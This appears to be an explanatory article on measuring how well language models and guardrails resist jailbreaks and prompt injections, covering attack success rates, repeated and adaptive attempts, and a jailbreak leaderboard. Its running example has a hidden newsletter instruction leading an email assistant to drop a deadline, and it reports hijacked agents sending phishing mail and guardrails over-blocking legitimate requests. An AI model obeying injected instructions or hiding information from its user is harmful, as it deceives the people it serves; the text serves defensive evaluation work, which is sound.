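# Comparing the adversarial robustness of language models and of guardrails

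## Models, guardrails and the attacks used to test them

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding tools and agents. An agent lets the model call software tools (search a mailbox, run code, pay an invoice) and feeds the results back to it as new input until the task is complete. Some people attack these systems to make them misbehave. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps to its rules and its task under attack, and a defence is anything meant to make attacks fail. Developers can train a model to resist attacks. They can also add a guardrail, which is a component outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them.

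Testers usually compare defences by attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test situations, in which an attack succeeds. Two such rates are comparable only if the tests behind them match. Much of the confusion over these rates starts with whether the testers attacked a bare model or a model with several filters around it.

### One request through a defended system

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant every morning to summarise her inbox and list what is due. Today the project office has emailed her to ask for a report by Friday. Her inbox also has a newsletter from an outside sender, which contains a hidden instruction for any assistant that reads it to ignore the project office's message.

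Her request first passes through an input filter, which finds no problem with it. The model receives her words together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and calls a tool to fetch the mail. The tool returns all the messages, including the hidden line. A guardrail can inspect this data before the model acts on it. If the line gets past, the model may treat it as ordinary newsletter text or may follow it. An assistant with wider permissions might also archive the deadline message, and a guardrail can check that tool call before it runs. Finally, an output filter examines the summary. This check is the hardest in this case, because a summary with one deadline missing looks like any other unless the filter also has access to the mailbox.

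Commercial agents roughly follow this layout. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one layer that inspects tool results before they reach the model and another that blocks dangerous tool calls the model makes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which describes similar protections for user inputs, tool interactions and final outputs. Guardrails can also work while the model is computing its answer, a stage that Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) list in *SoK* alongside checks before and after the model.

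A guardrail's robustness also depends on how much of the exchange it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used two classifiers (models that sort text into permitted and forbidden), one for the user's prompt and one that received only the response. Attackers exploited this with responses that looked harmless without the prompt. The new system checks the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This increased the compute used by the safeguards by about half, so the team added a first classifier that needs less compute and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the second. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model produces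 internally. A probe uses these numbers without changing the model, so it still counts as a guardrail.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The hidden line in the newsletter can work because the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the newsletter all reach the model through the same channel, and nothing in that channel reliably separates commands from material to be summarised. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that sends commands to a database through a field meant for data.

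A prompt injection is an instruction that makes a model or agent depart from its assigned task. It is direct when the attacker types it into the assistant, and indirect when it sits in data the agent reads, like the line in the newsletter. In an indirect injection, the attacker never interacts with the assistant, and the person harmed is often the assistant's user.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its rules forbid. Suppose the worker's employer requires every summary to include every deadline, and she persuades the assistant to ignore the message about Friday's deadline so that she can say she never saw it. She has jailbroken the assistant, and her input is also a direct prompt injection because the assistant has left its assigned task. The two terms often overlap in this way.

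Researchers use "prompt injection" and related terms loosely. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, prefer "prompt attack" for the whole family of attacks, because some authors reserve "prompt injection" for the indirect kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A reader who sees a success rate for "prompt injection" should therefore check which kind the testers used.

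### Robustness in the model, protection around it

Any robustness a model gains from training is part of the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, gets that robustness too. Whoever runs the system controls its guardrails and can retune them, replace them or switch them off without changing the model.

When both are present, an attack has to get past both. Wang and colleagues put this as a formal condition. Write P for the prompt, R for the model's response and G for the attacker's harmful goal. Against a guardrail that checks prompts, a jailbreak succeeds only if

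Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where Assess is the guardrail's verdict and Judge is a test of whether the response fulfils the goal. An attack that slips past the guardrail and then meets a refusal from the model has failed, and a count of what the guardrail missed will overstate how often the whole system gives way.

Multiplying the failure rates of a guardrail and a model gives the failure rate of the pair only if the two fail independently. If each fails on one attack in ten, independent failures would mean that one attack in a hundred gets past both. But NIST warns that detection systems built on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. In the worst case, both fail on the same attacks, so one in ten still succeeds and the guardrail adds nothing. Only testing the two together can show where a real system falls between these limits.

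Many testers can't test a model on its own, because they reach it through a company's app or programming interface (API), where guardrails may already be running. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers on Fable check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. In Anthropic's apps, an older model normally answers a blocked request, but through the API the request stops unless the customer has set up a replacement.

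*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, reports how the testing firm Vals AI scored the first Claude Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions in June 2026. The score was 93.18% when an older model filled in for blocked answers and 55.56% when Vals AI counted the blocks as failures. Replacement models can also change the results of attack tests. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent without its injection-specific guardrails, 29 attack attempts (2.64%) succeeded, 21 of them in sessions where a replacement model had taken over. The 2.64% therefore mostly reflects the weaknesses of other models. With the strongest guardrails on, no attempt succeeded.

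Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic says that in one outside benchmark, its own models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while rival models, as far as it knows, ran on public interfaces that may include extra safeguards.

### The parts of a test

A scenario is one test situation with a defined forbidden outcome. Here the situation is the inbox and the request for a summary, and the forbidden outcome is a summary that leaves out Friday's deadline. An attempt is one try by an attacker against one system in one scenario, such as sending one version of the newsletter to one assistant. A successful attempt is a break.

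A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. A program could search the summary for the word "Friday", but it would wrongly record a break if the assistant had written "due at the end of the week". Harder cases need more elaborate judges. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each weapons-related question and then grade the responses against it. A response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

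Attacks come from researchers, automated tools and, increasingly, the public. A red-team arena is a public platform that lets many people compete to break AI systems and records every attempt. On Gandalf, the arena that Pfister and colleagues built at the security company Lakera, players try to extract a secret password from a model. Success is easy to judge because the player either gets the password or does not. The team has released 279,000 of the recorded attacks. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. That competition is closer to the newsletter example, with agents that process emails, documents and code. CAISI reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

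### The two errors a defence can make

A defence can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a legitimate request. Suppose a colleague writes to the office worker, "Please ignore my message about the deadline, it has moved to Monday." The wording resembles that of the attack, so a guardrail that reacts to the wording will withhold an email she needs. To measure the second kind of failure, testers run legitimate requests, called benign traffic, through the defence and record its false positive rate, the share of these requests it blocks.

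Neither error means much without the other. A guardrail that blocks everything stops every attack and is useless, as Pfister and colleagues point out. They express the developer's problem as a weighted sum,

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR,

in which Q measures security, for example the share of attackers who never succeed, R measures usefulness, for example the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. Suppose guardrail A defeats 99% of attackers and lets 90% of legitimate sessions finish, while guardrail B does the reverse. With λ at one half they tie. A company that cares more about security should buy A, and one that cares more about its users' convenience should buy B, although both have seen the same test results. Most guardrails can also be set stricter or looser, so a single product can occupy several such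 positions.

Even low flag rates affect many requests at scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the earlier Anthropic system flagged 0.38% of production traffic and its successor flags 0.05%, or 3,800 and 500 requests per million. Some of those flags may be correct, since production traffic is not purely benign, so 500 per million is an upper limit on the newer system's mistaken flags.

Defences inside the model can do damage that counting blocked requests misses. Pfister and colleagues found that protective instructions in a system prompt can make answers worse without causing a refusal. For such cases they suggest comparing the length of responses with and without the defence, a crude measure that can still pick up some of the damage.

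### Who relies on the comparisons

Developers use attack tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and how strict its guardrails should be. The networking company Cisco has proposed holding a new version for further safety review if its results worsen by more than three percentage points on the most successful types of attack (SC Media, *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*). Guardrails can also be too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives.

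Buyers have to choose a model, a configuration and perhaps a separate guardrail product. On a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against the best model and 94.3% of the time against the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The worst was an open-weight model, and a firm that hosts such a model itself does so without a vendor's guardrails. Settings matter too, since switching on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5% in Cisco's tests. Vendors' own documents are of limited help because the large labs test for prompt injection with different tools and datasets, as VentureBeat shows in a grid made for security teams.

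Governments use comparisons to judge risk, and sometimes to decide who may have a model. CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models, and in some cases the hijacked models sent phishing emails. In mid-2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique prompted the controls, and that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so an official judging the models' safety would also need the classifier's false positive rate and its record against attackers who know about it and change their methods.

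## What an attack success rate measures and when two can be compared

Gray Swan reports an attack success rate of 2.3% for the best model on its tracker, and Anthropic reports 2.64% for Fable 5.1 without injection-specific guardrails. We can't tell from these figures which system is more robust, because Gray Swan counted a success if any of 15 attacks worked, while Anthropic counted every attempt separately. If 2.64% of single attempts succeed against a model, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds may be much higher.

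The label "attack success rate" (ASR) covers several quantities, and one set of results can produce all of them. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of an attack and tries each version once in each of ten scenarios. Twelve of the 100 attempts succeed. These successes occur in six scenarios, and the most effective version works in three. The tester can truthfully report 12% (the share of attempts that succeeded), 60% (the share of scenarios that any version broke) or 30% (the share that the best version broke). The 30% probably overstates the attack's success rate, because the tester picked the best version after seeing the results, and it may do worse on new scenarios. The 60% is an ASR@10, where ASR@k is the share of scenarios broken at least once in k attempts.

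*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreak studies often leave unclear which quantity they report, and that their code often omits the calculation. Technical labels are unreliable too, since one study the paper discusses uses "Top-1" for a figure like the 60% above and another uses it for a figure like the 30%.

### The quantity behind the rate

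Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft explain the problem by analogy with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the 65% to estimate the chance of survival in a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. To call the new treatment better, doctors also have to decide that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, since it leaves out side effects and cost.

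An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. Its estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, which has a definite value only once the tester has specified

- a success criterion, the rule for which responses count as a break;
- a distribution of goals, the range of things attackers might want from the system and how much weight each one gets;
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's knowledge, access and number of attempts, and the settings of the system.

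For a single attempt, the estimand is

Pr[s(R, P) = 1],

where P is a request drawn from the distribution of goals, R is the system's response to the attack under the stated conditions, and s equals 1 if the response meets the success criterion. If the attacker has k attempts, the estimand becomes the probability that at least one of k responses meets it. This is a different quantity, and it is usually larger.

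For the email assistant that summarises an office worker's inbox, the success criterion might be that the summary leaves out a deadline. The distribution of goals might cover every deadline an outsider could want to hide from staff. The conditions might let the attacker send one newsletter a day without ever seeing the summary. If a tester lets the attacker read each summary and try again, the conditions change and so does the estimand, even if the assistant and inbox stay the same.

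In practice, the tester uses a finite list of test requests to approximate the distribution of goals, and a judge to approximate the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two estimands would support the claim. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its own estimand.

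A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence. Enrolling more patients or reporting confidence intervals would not help, because both address only sampling variation. Accurate measurement isn't enough by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", and who could measure this perfectly without learning anything about safety.

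Running the same test on every system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. To compare toxic speech in English and in French fairly, testers need different material for each language. And if a developer has trained a new version of a model on the test questions, the same test no longer measures the same thing for the old version and the new one.

These conditions apply when someone uses attack success rates to rank systems or attacks. Red-teaming is still useful when they aren't met, because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate, and a developer can fix it.

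### Best of 392 against a single response

The case studies in the Microsoft paper use Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. The percentages in these studies don't apply to current systems, but the same methodological errors can occur with any model.

In the first case, Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak method that varies the settings a model uses to pick its next word. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for an established attack. Their method tried 49 settings and took eight responses at each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. The older attack had one response per request.

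The difference in attempts could account for much of the gap. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeds. The older method also produced 500 candidate attacks for each request during its search, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have scored 392 of those. Huang and colleagues' method may still be stronger, but the published comparison can't show whether it is.

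To see how much the settings mattered, the Microsoft team took 49 responses at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost all of them. When one success in 49 was enough, the rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response average, but even a small chance per response makes at least one success in 49 much more likely.

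Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 tries worked, but they gave the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 tries too, and it succeeded for 83% of requests on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%.

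The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the gap between them means little. The team also used a very high temperature of 2.0, so plain repetition might not work at ordinary settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it can. They sent 50 harmful requests to the same model 100 times each, unchanged, at the default temperature of the software they ran it on. Using a language model as the judge, they had found no successes in their main test, which used one response per request. With 100 responses and the same judge, they found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%, while a cruder judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave 100%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

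Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two jailbreak methods. Against Vicuna, another small open-weight model, the first method scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and the second scored 32% with one. When both had at most five responses, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The change also cut the first method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers ran each version only once, on 50 requests.

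Comparisons between defences can also mislead when the number of attempts differs. If one company tests its guardrail with a single response per request and another allows 50, the first will probably report a lower attack success rate even if the guardrails are equally good. Sending the plain request, without the attack, the same number of times shows how much of the success rate comes from repeated attempts alone.

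### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

Two tests with the same number of attempts can still mislead if the requests are poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%.

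Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, which is a simpler explanation for such figures than that the models were very unsafe. One request in the adult content category asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. The team also compared the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. A helpful answer would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. Often the request asked whether the model could help with a forbidden task but didn't give the details needed to do it.

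Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks worked especially well for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with success rates above 80%, although OpenAI prohibits such use. The requests they tested don't support that conclusion. Comparisons between categories are also doubtful because nobody had checked that the requests in each were equally hard to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another.

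Harmless requests in a test set also favour overcautious defences. If a fifth of the "attacks" are legitimate questions, a guardrail that blocks them appears more robust than one that correctly lets them through, even though a buyer would want to avoid those false positives. Errors by the judge can distort a comparison too, especially if the judge makes more of them on one system than on another.

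### How repeated attempts reverse a ranking

The effect of repetition is easy to calculate if attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no influence on the next. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one break is therefore

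1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and 63% for 100. ASR@k is the average of this chance for k attempts over all the scenarios in the test, each with its own p.

An attack on an imaginary System A has a 1% chance of success in every scenario. An attack on an imaginary System B has a 40% chance of success in 5% of scenarios and no chance in the rest.

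| Attempts per scenario | ASR of System A | ASR of System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

On a single attempt, System A looks twice as robust as System B. By the fifth attempt System B looks more robust, and after 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded in 63% of scenarios against System A and 5% against System B. Both results are correct. A company should prefer A if it is worried about attackers who try once and move on, and B if it expects attackers to keep working on the same goal.

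The choice changes again if the attacker doesn't care which scenario breaks. If the attacker picks a scenario at random for each of 100 attempts, every attempt has a 1% chance of success against A and a 2% chance against B, so the chance of at least one break is 63% against A and 87% against B. Nobody should calculate ASR@k by putting an average success rate into the formula, because ASR@k depends on how the vulnerability is spread across scenarios, which an average doesn't show. For System B, this would give 87% at 100 attempts, when the true ASR@100 is 5%.

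*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in tests of several jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1 mini. A method that randomly alters the text of a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

If testers have made at least k attempts in every scenario, they can estimate ASR@k directly. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts in a scenario succeeded. If someone picks ten of the 100 at random, the chance that they include at least one of the two breaks is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%. The average of this figure over all scenarios is the estimate of ASR@10. In general, for n attempts with c breaks, each scenario contributes

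1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

This method can't estimate success rates for more attempts than were already made, and making 1,000 attempts in every scenario can be expensive. Putting each scenario's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates for larger k, but these can be far too low for scenarios with no breaks so far. If p is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The estimated chance of a break is then zero for any number of attempts, although the true chance within 1,000 attempts is 63%.

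An alternative is to fit a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. The rates for different values of k come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some rates are much less certain than others. Also, a straight line may fit only when k is large. In tests on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, this method often predicted success rates above 100%.

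Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how the chance of success varies from one scenario to another. Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to jailbreaks in a method they call SABER. They treat the values of p as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α is well below 1, the curve puts many scenarios very close to zero. SABER has three steps:

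1. Make n attempts in each scenario and count the breaks.
2. Find the α and β under which those counts are most likely.
3. Use the fitted curve to calculate what share of scenarios would survive N attempts.

For large N, the surviving share is roughly a constant multiplied by N^(−α). The same constant applies at n attempts, where the testers have already measured the share. Dividing one expression by the other removes the constant and leaves

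ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

Suppose ASR@100 is 20% and α is 0.3. After 100 attempts, 80% of scenarios remain unbroken. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies this share by (100/1,000)^0.3, which is about one half. About 40% of scenarios then survive, so ASR@1000 is about 60%. Another tenfold increase halves the share again and brings the rate to about 80%. To reach 90%, the attacker would need roughly 100,000 attempts per scenario. A larger α means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite at one point, which contradicts their own formula.)

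To test SABER, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, with three jailbreak methods, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from samples of 100. Across the 12 combinations of method, model and judge, SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In its largest error, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. It underestimated risk more than it overestimated it, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test.

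Their results also show that which of two models looks more robust can change with the number of attempts. The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β), so the fitted values give a rough success rate for a single attempt. For the random-alteration attack, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, that rate is about 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for GPT-4.1 mini. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were about 98% for Llama and 93% for GPT. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt figures would think Llama far more robust. With the other judge, the rates after 1,000 attempts were almost equal, at about 88% and 89%.

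The forecasts depend on the Beta distribution being roughly right. In Feng and colleagues' statistical checks, it fitted nine of the 12 combinations. Under a Beta distribution every scenario breaks eventually, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100%, whereas System B's rate never rises above 5%. For such cases, Feng and colleagues extend the model to include a share of scenarios that can't break. But after 100 failures in a row, a tester can't tell whether a scenario is impossible to break or just very hard.

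Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this limit is general. With n attempts per scenario, the data usually can't determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many scenarios the tester adds. They also derive bounds on that rate without assuming a particular curve. If all n attempts fail in a share u of scenarios, the share in which a larger number N of attempts would all fail lies between u^(N/n) and u.

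In the worked example, u is 0.8 and N/n is 10, so the surviving share lies between 0.8^10, or 11%, and 80%. ASR@1000 could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 89%, even before allowing for sampling error. The low end assumes that the scenarios that survived the first 100 attempts can never break, and the high end that all scenarios are equally hard, with a 0.22% chance of success per attempt. Both cases are compatible with the data and the formula, and SABER's 60% comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

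The full record of breaks in each scenario can narrow this range. Singh and Singh calculated such ranges for public data on mathematics and programming problems, where a success is a correct answer and the same statistics apply. For one set of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem, the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%. These ranges don't include the uncertainty from having a limited number of problems.

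A Beta forecast can be badly wrong even when it is based on 64 attempts. For a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while the longer record pointed to about 0.2%. More flexible curves, such as the combination of several Beta distributions in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), may help, but they also depend on an assumption about attempts that nobody has made.

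The two kinds of analysis lead to different advice about how to divide a fixed number of attempts among scenarios. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, about ten attempts in each of 1,000 scenarios gave the most stable estimate of α. That split is a good choice if the Beta distribution holds, but if it may not, more attempts per scenario are worthwhile, because only they can reveal the rare successes on which a long-run forecast depends.

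### When the attacker learns

All these forecasts also assume that each attempt is independent of the ones before, but an attacker sees what failed and changes the attack. Kazdan and colleagues say that their method excludes adaptive jailbreaks, in which each prompt builds on earlier results. The chance of success may then rise from one attempt to the next, in which case a forecast based on a fixed p will be too low. The chance can also fall, such as when the operator suspends accounts after several suspicious requests.

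*CoER* (2026) measured how much learning helps an attacker. A trained attacker had up to three injections per case against an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. It succeeded in about 39% of 1,187 cases with feedback from earlier attempts, and in about 30% without any feedback or memory. The attacker was allowed the same number of injections both times, so the nine-point difference came from what it could learn.

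The effect can be much larger with more attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with one that the attacker revised over up to 64 attempts. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, and the revised ones on 31% to 95%. Part of this increase comes from having 64 tries instead of one, but for some agents repetition can't explain all of it. Against the agent built on Kimi K2, the fixed injection succeeded on 0.59% of tasks and the revised ones on 95%. If the 0.59% rate is accurate, 64 independent repeats of the fixed injection could have succeeded on less than a third of the tasks, even if every task were equally vulnerable, which is the best case for the attacker.

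The ranking also changed. With fixed injections, Kimi K2 was among the three most robust agents, with an attack success rate of 0.59% compared with 2.05% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker could adapt, Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the seven agents, 31%, and Kimi K2 had the highest. A buyer who used the fixed test to choose between the two would have picked Kimi K2, the less robust one against adaptive attackers.

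Learning from failed attempts doesn't always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an automated attacker that had ten turns against a monitored model and could see which of its earlier attempts had failed. In initial experiments, it did no better than independent repeats of its first turn would have done. Whether feedback helps seems to depend on the attacker's skill and on how much the system's responses reveal, so testers have to measure its effect with the kind of attacker they are worried about.

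*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) includes the attacker in the definition of its main measure, the share of scenarios that resist k adaptive attempts. This share is 100% minus ASR@k for an adaptive attacker. In the experiments, teams of attacking agents had a fixed limit of 320 attempts in total. The Gemini models ran without safety classifiers or other protections outside the model, so the results describe the models alone.

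## Why frontier models are easier to compare

Suppose the company behind the email assistant wants to replace its model with one from another developer. Its engineers can change the model and keep everything else the same: the inbox, the tools, the newsletter with the hidden line, the number of attempts and the judge. If the summary leaves out Friday's deadline in 30 of 100 attempts with the old model and in 10 of 100 with the new one, the difference is due to either the model or chance.

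Frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, suit this kind of swap. They all accept a conversation as input and return text or tool calls, so a tester can send each of them the same attack. An agent's other parts work with any of them, so the tester can also put each model into the same agent and the same scenario. Write A(M, E) for the attack success rate of model M in a test environment E, which covers the agent, the scenarios, the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge. The tester can then estimate

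A(M₁, E) − A(M₂, E),

in which only the model differs.

A buyer also needs to know how useful each model is. Developers and independent evaluators already publish scores on tests of coding, science and office work, so the tester doesn't have to measure this from scratch. Each model also comes with a default configuration that most customers use, whereas the buyer of a guardrail has to decide how strict to make it.

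Competitors can even test each other's models. OpenAI reports that in the summer of 2025, it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests, including jailbreaks, on the other's public models.

### One toolkit, four models

The most direct use of the swap for jailbreaks comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., July 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. The software drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

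Each combination is a template that can carry any harmful request. The team wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the purpose, and outside experts reviewed these to remove questions with ordinary legitimate uses. The team also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each gave harmful answers to one request, and Grok did so for 15, so repetition alone explains little of the jailbreaks' success.

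FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, or 54 of 72. Testing every combination on every request would have taken over two million conversations, so the team worked in stages. They first tested each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They then tested it on 24 new requests, and only those that succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72. This procedure loses few universal jailbreaks, because one that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

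| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an experienced attacker would hardly need to search. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones (the rank correlation was 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain). For these two models, a low-effort random search was therefore a good way to predict which domains an expert could attack successfully, but it can't predict this for the two models that never broke.

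In the technical results, $58 buys a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the attack as working in every domain, but neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak in biology. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten in biology under expert attack, so xAI seems to have fixed that domain while leaving the other four about as weak as before, or weaker.

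A separate ranking gives some support to the overall order. F5 (2026), a company that sells network security, added Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 to its leaderboard in August. Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

### What a cost adds to a success rate

An attack success rate doesn't account for the resources each attempt took. *Risk Under Pressure* notes that the computation behind different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude, and proposes measuring robustness by how much computation an attacker needs. FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars instead.

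Measuring the effort an attacker needs can also distinguish models that have the same average attack success rate. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed against each of two models. Against the first, one jailbreak in 20 works on every request and the others never work. Against the second, every jailbreak works on 5% of requests. An attacker who wants a jailbreak that works on every request will need to try about 20 candidates against the first model, and will never find one for the second.

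FAR.AI's headline figure is simple. It divides the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker can stop after finding one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who does. This attacker picks candidates at random, tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors face 103 requests in total, enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is roughly

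price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried.

Suppose a request costs two cents, a tenth of candidates pass the first screen and one in 50 candidates is universal. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate and tests 50 candidates, which costs $17.50. If one in 500 were universal, the search would cost $175.

Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate when the successful jailbreaks resemble each other, reasoning that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas. The adjustment is reasonable for measuring how many weaknesses a model has but doubtful for measuring cost, because someone who draws at random from a fixed pool finds a working jailbreak equally fast whether or not the working ones are alike.

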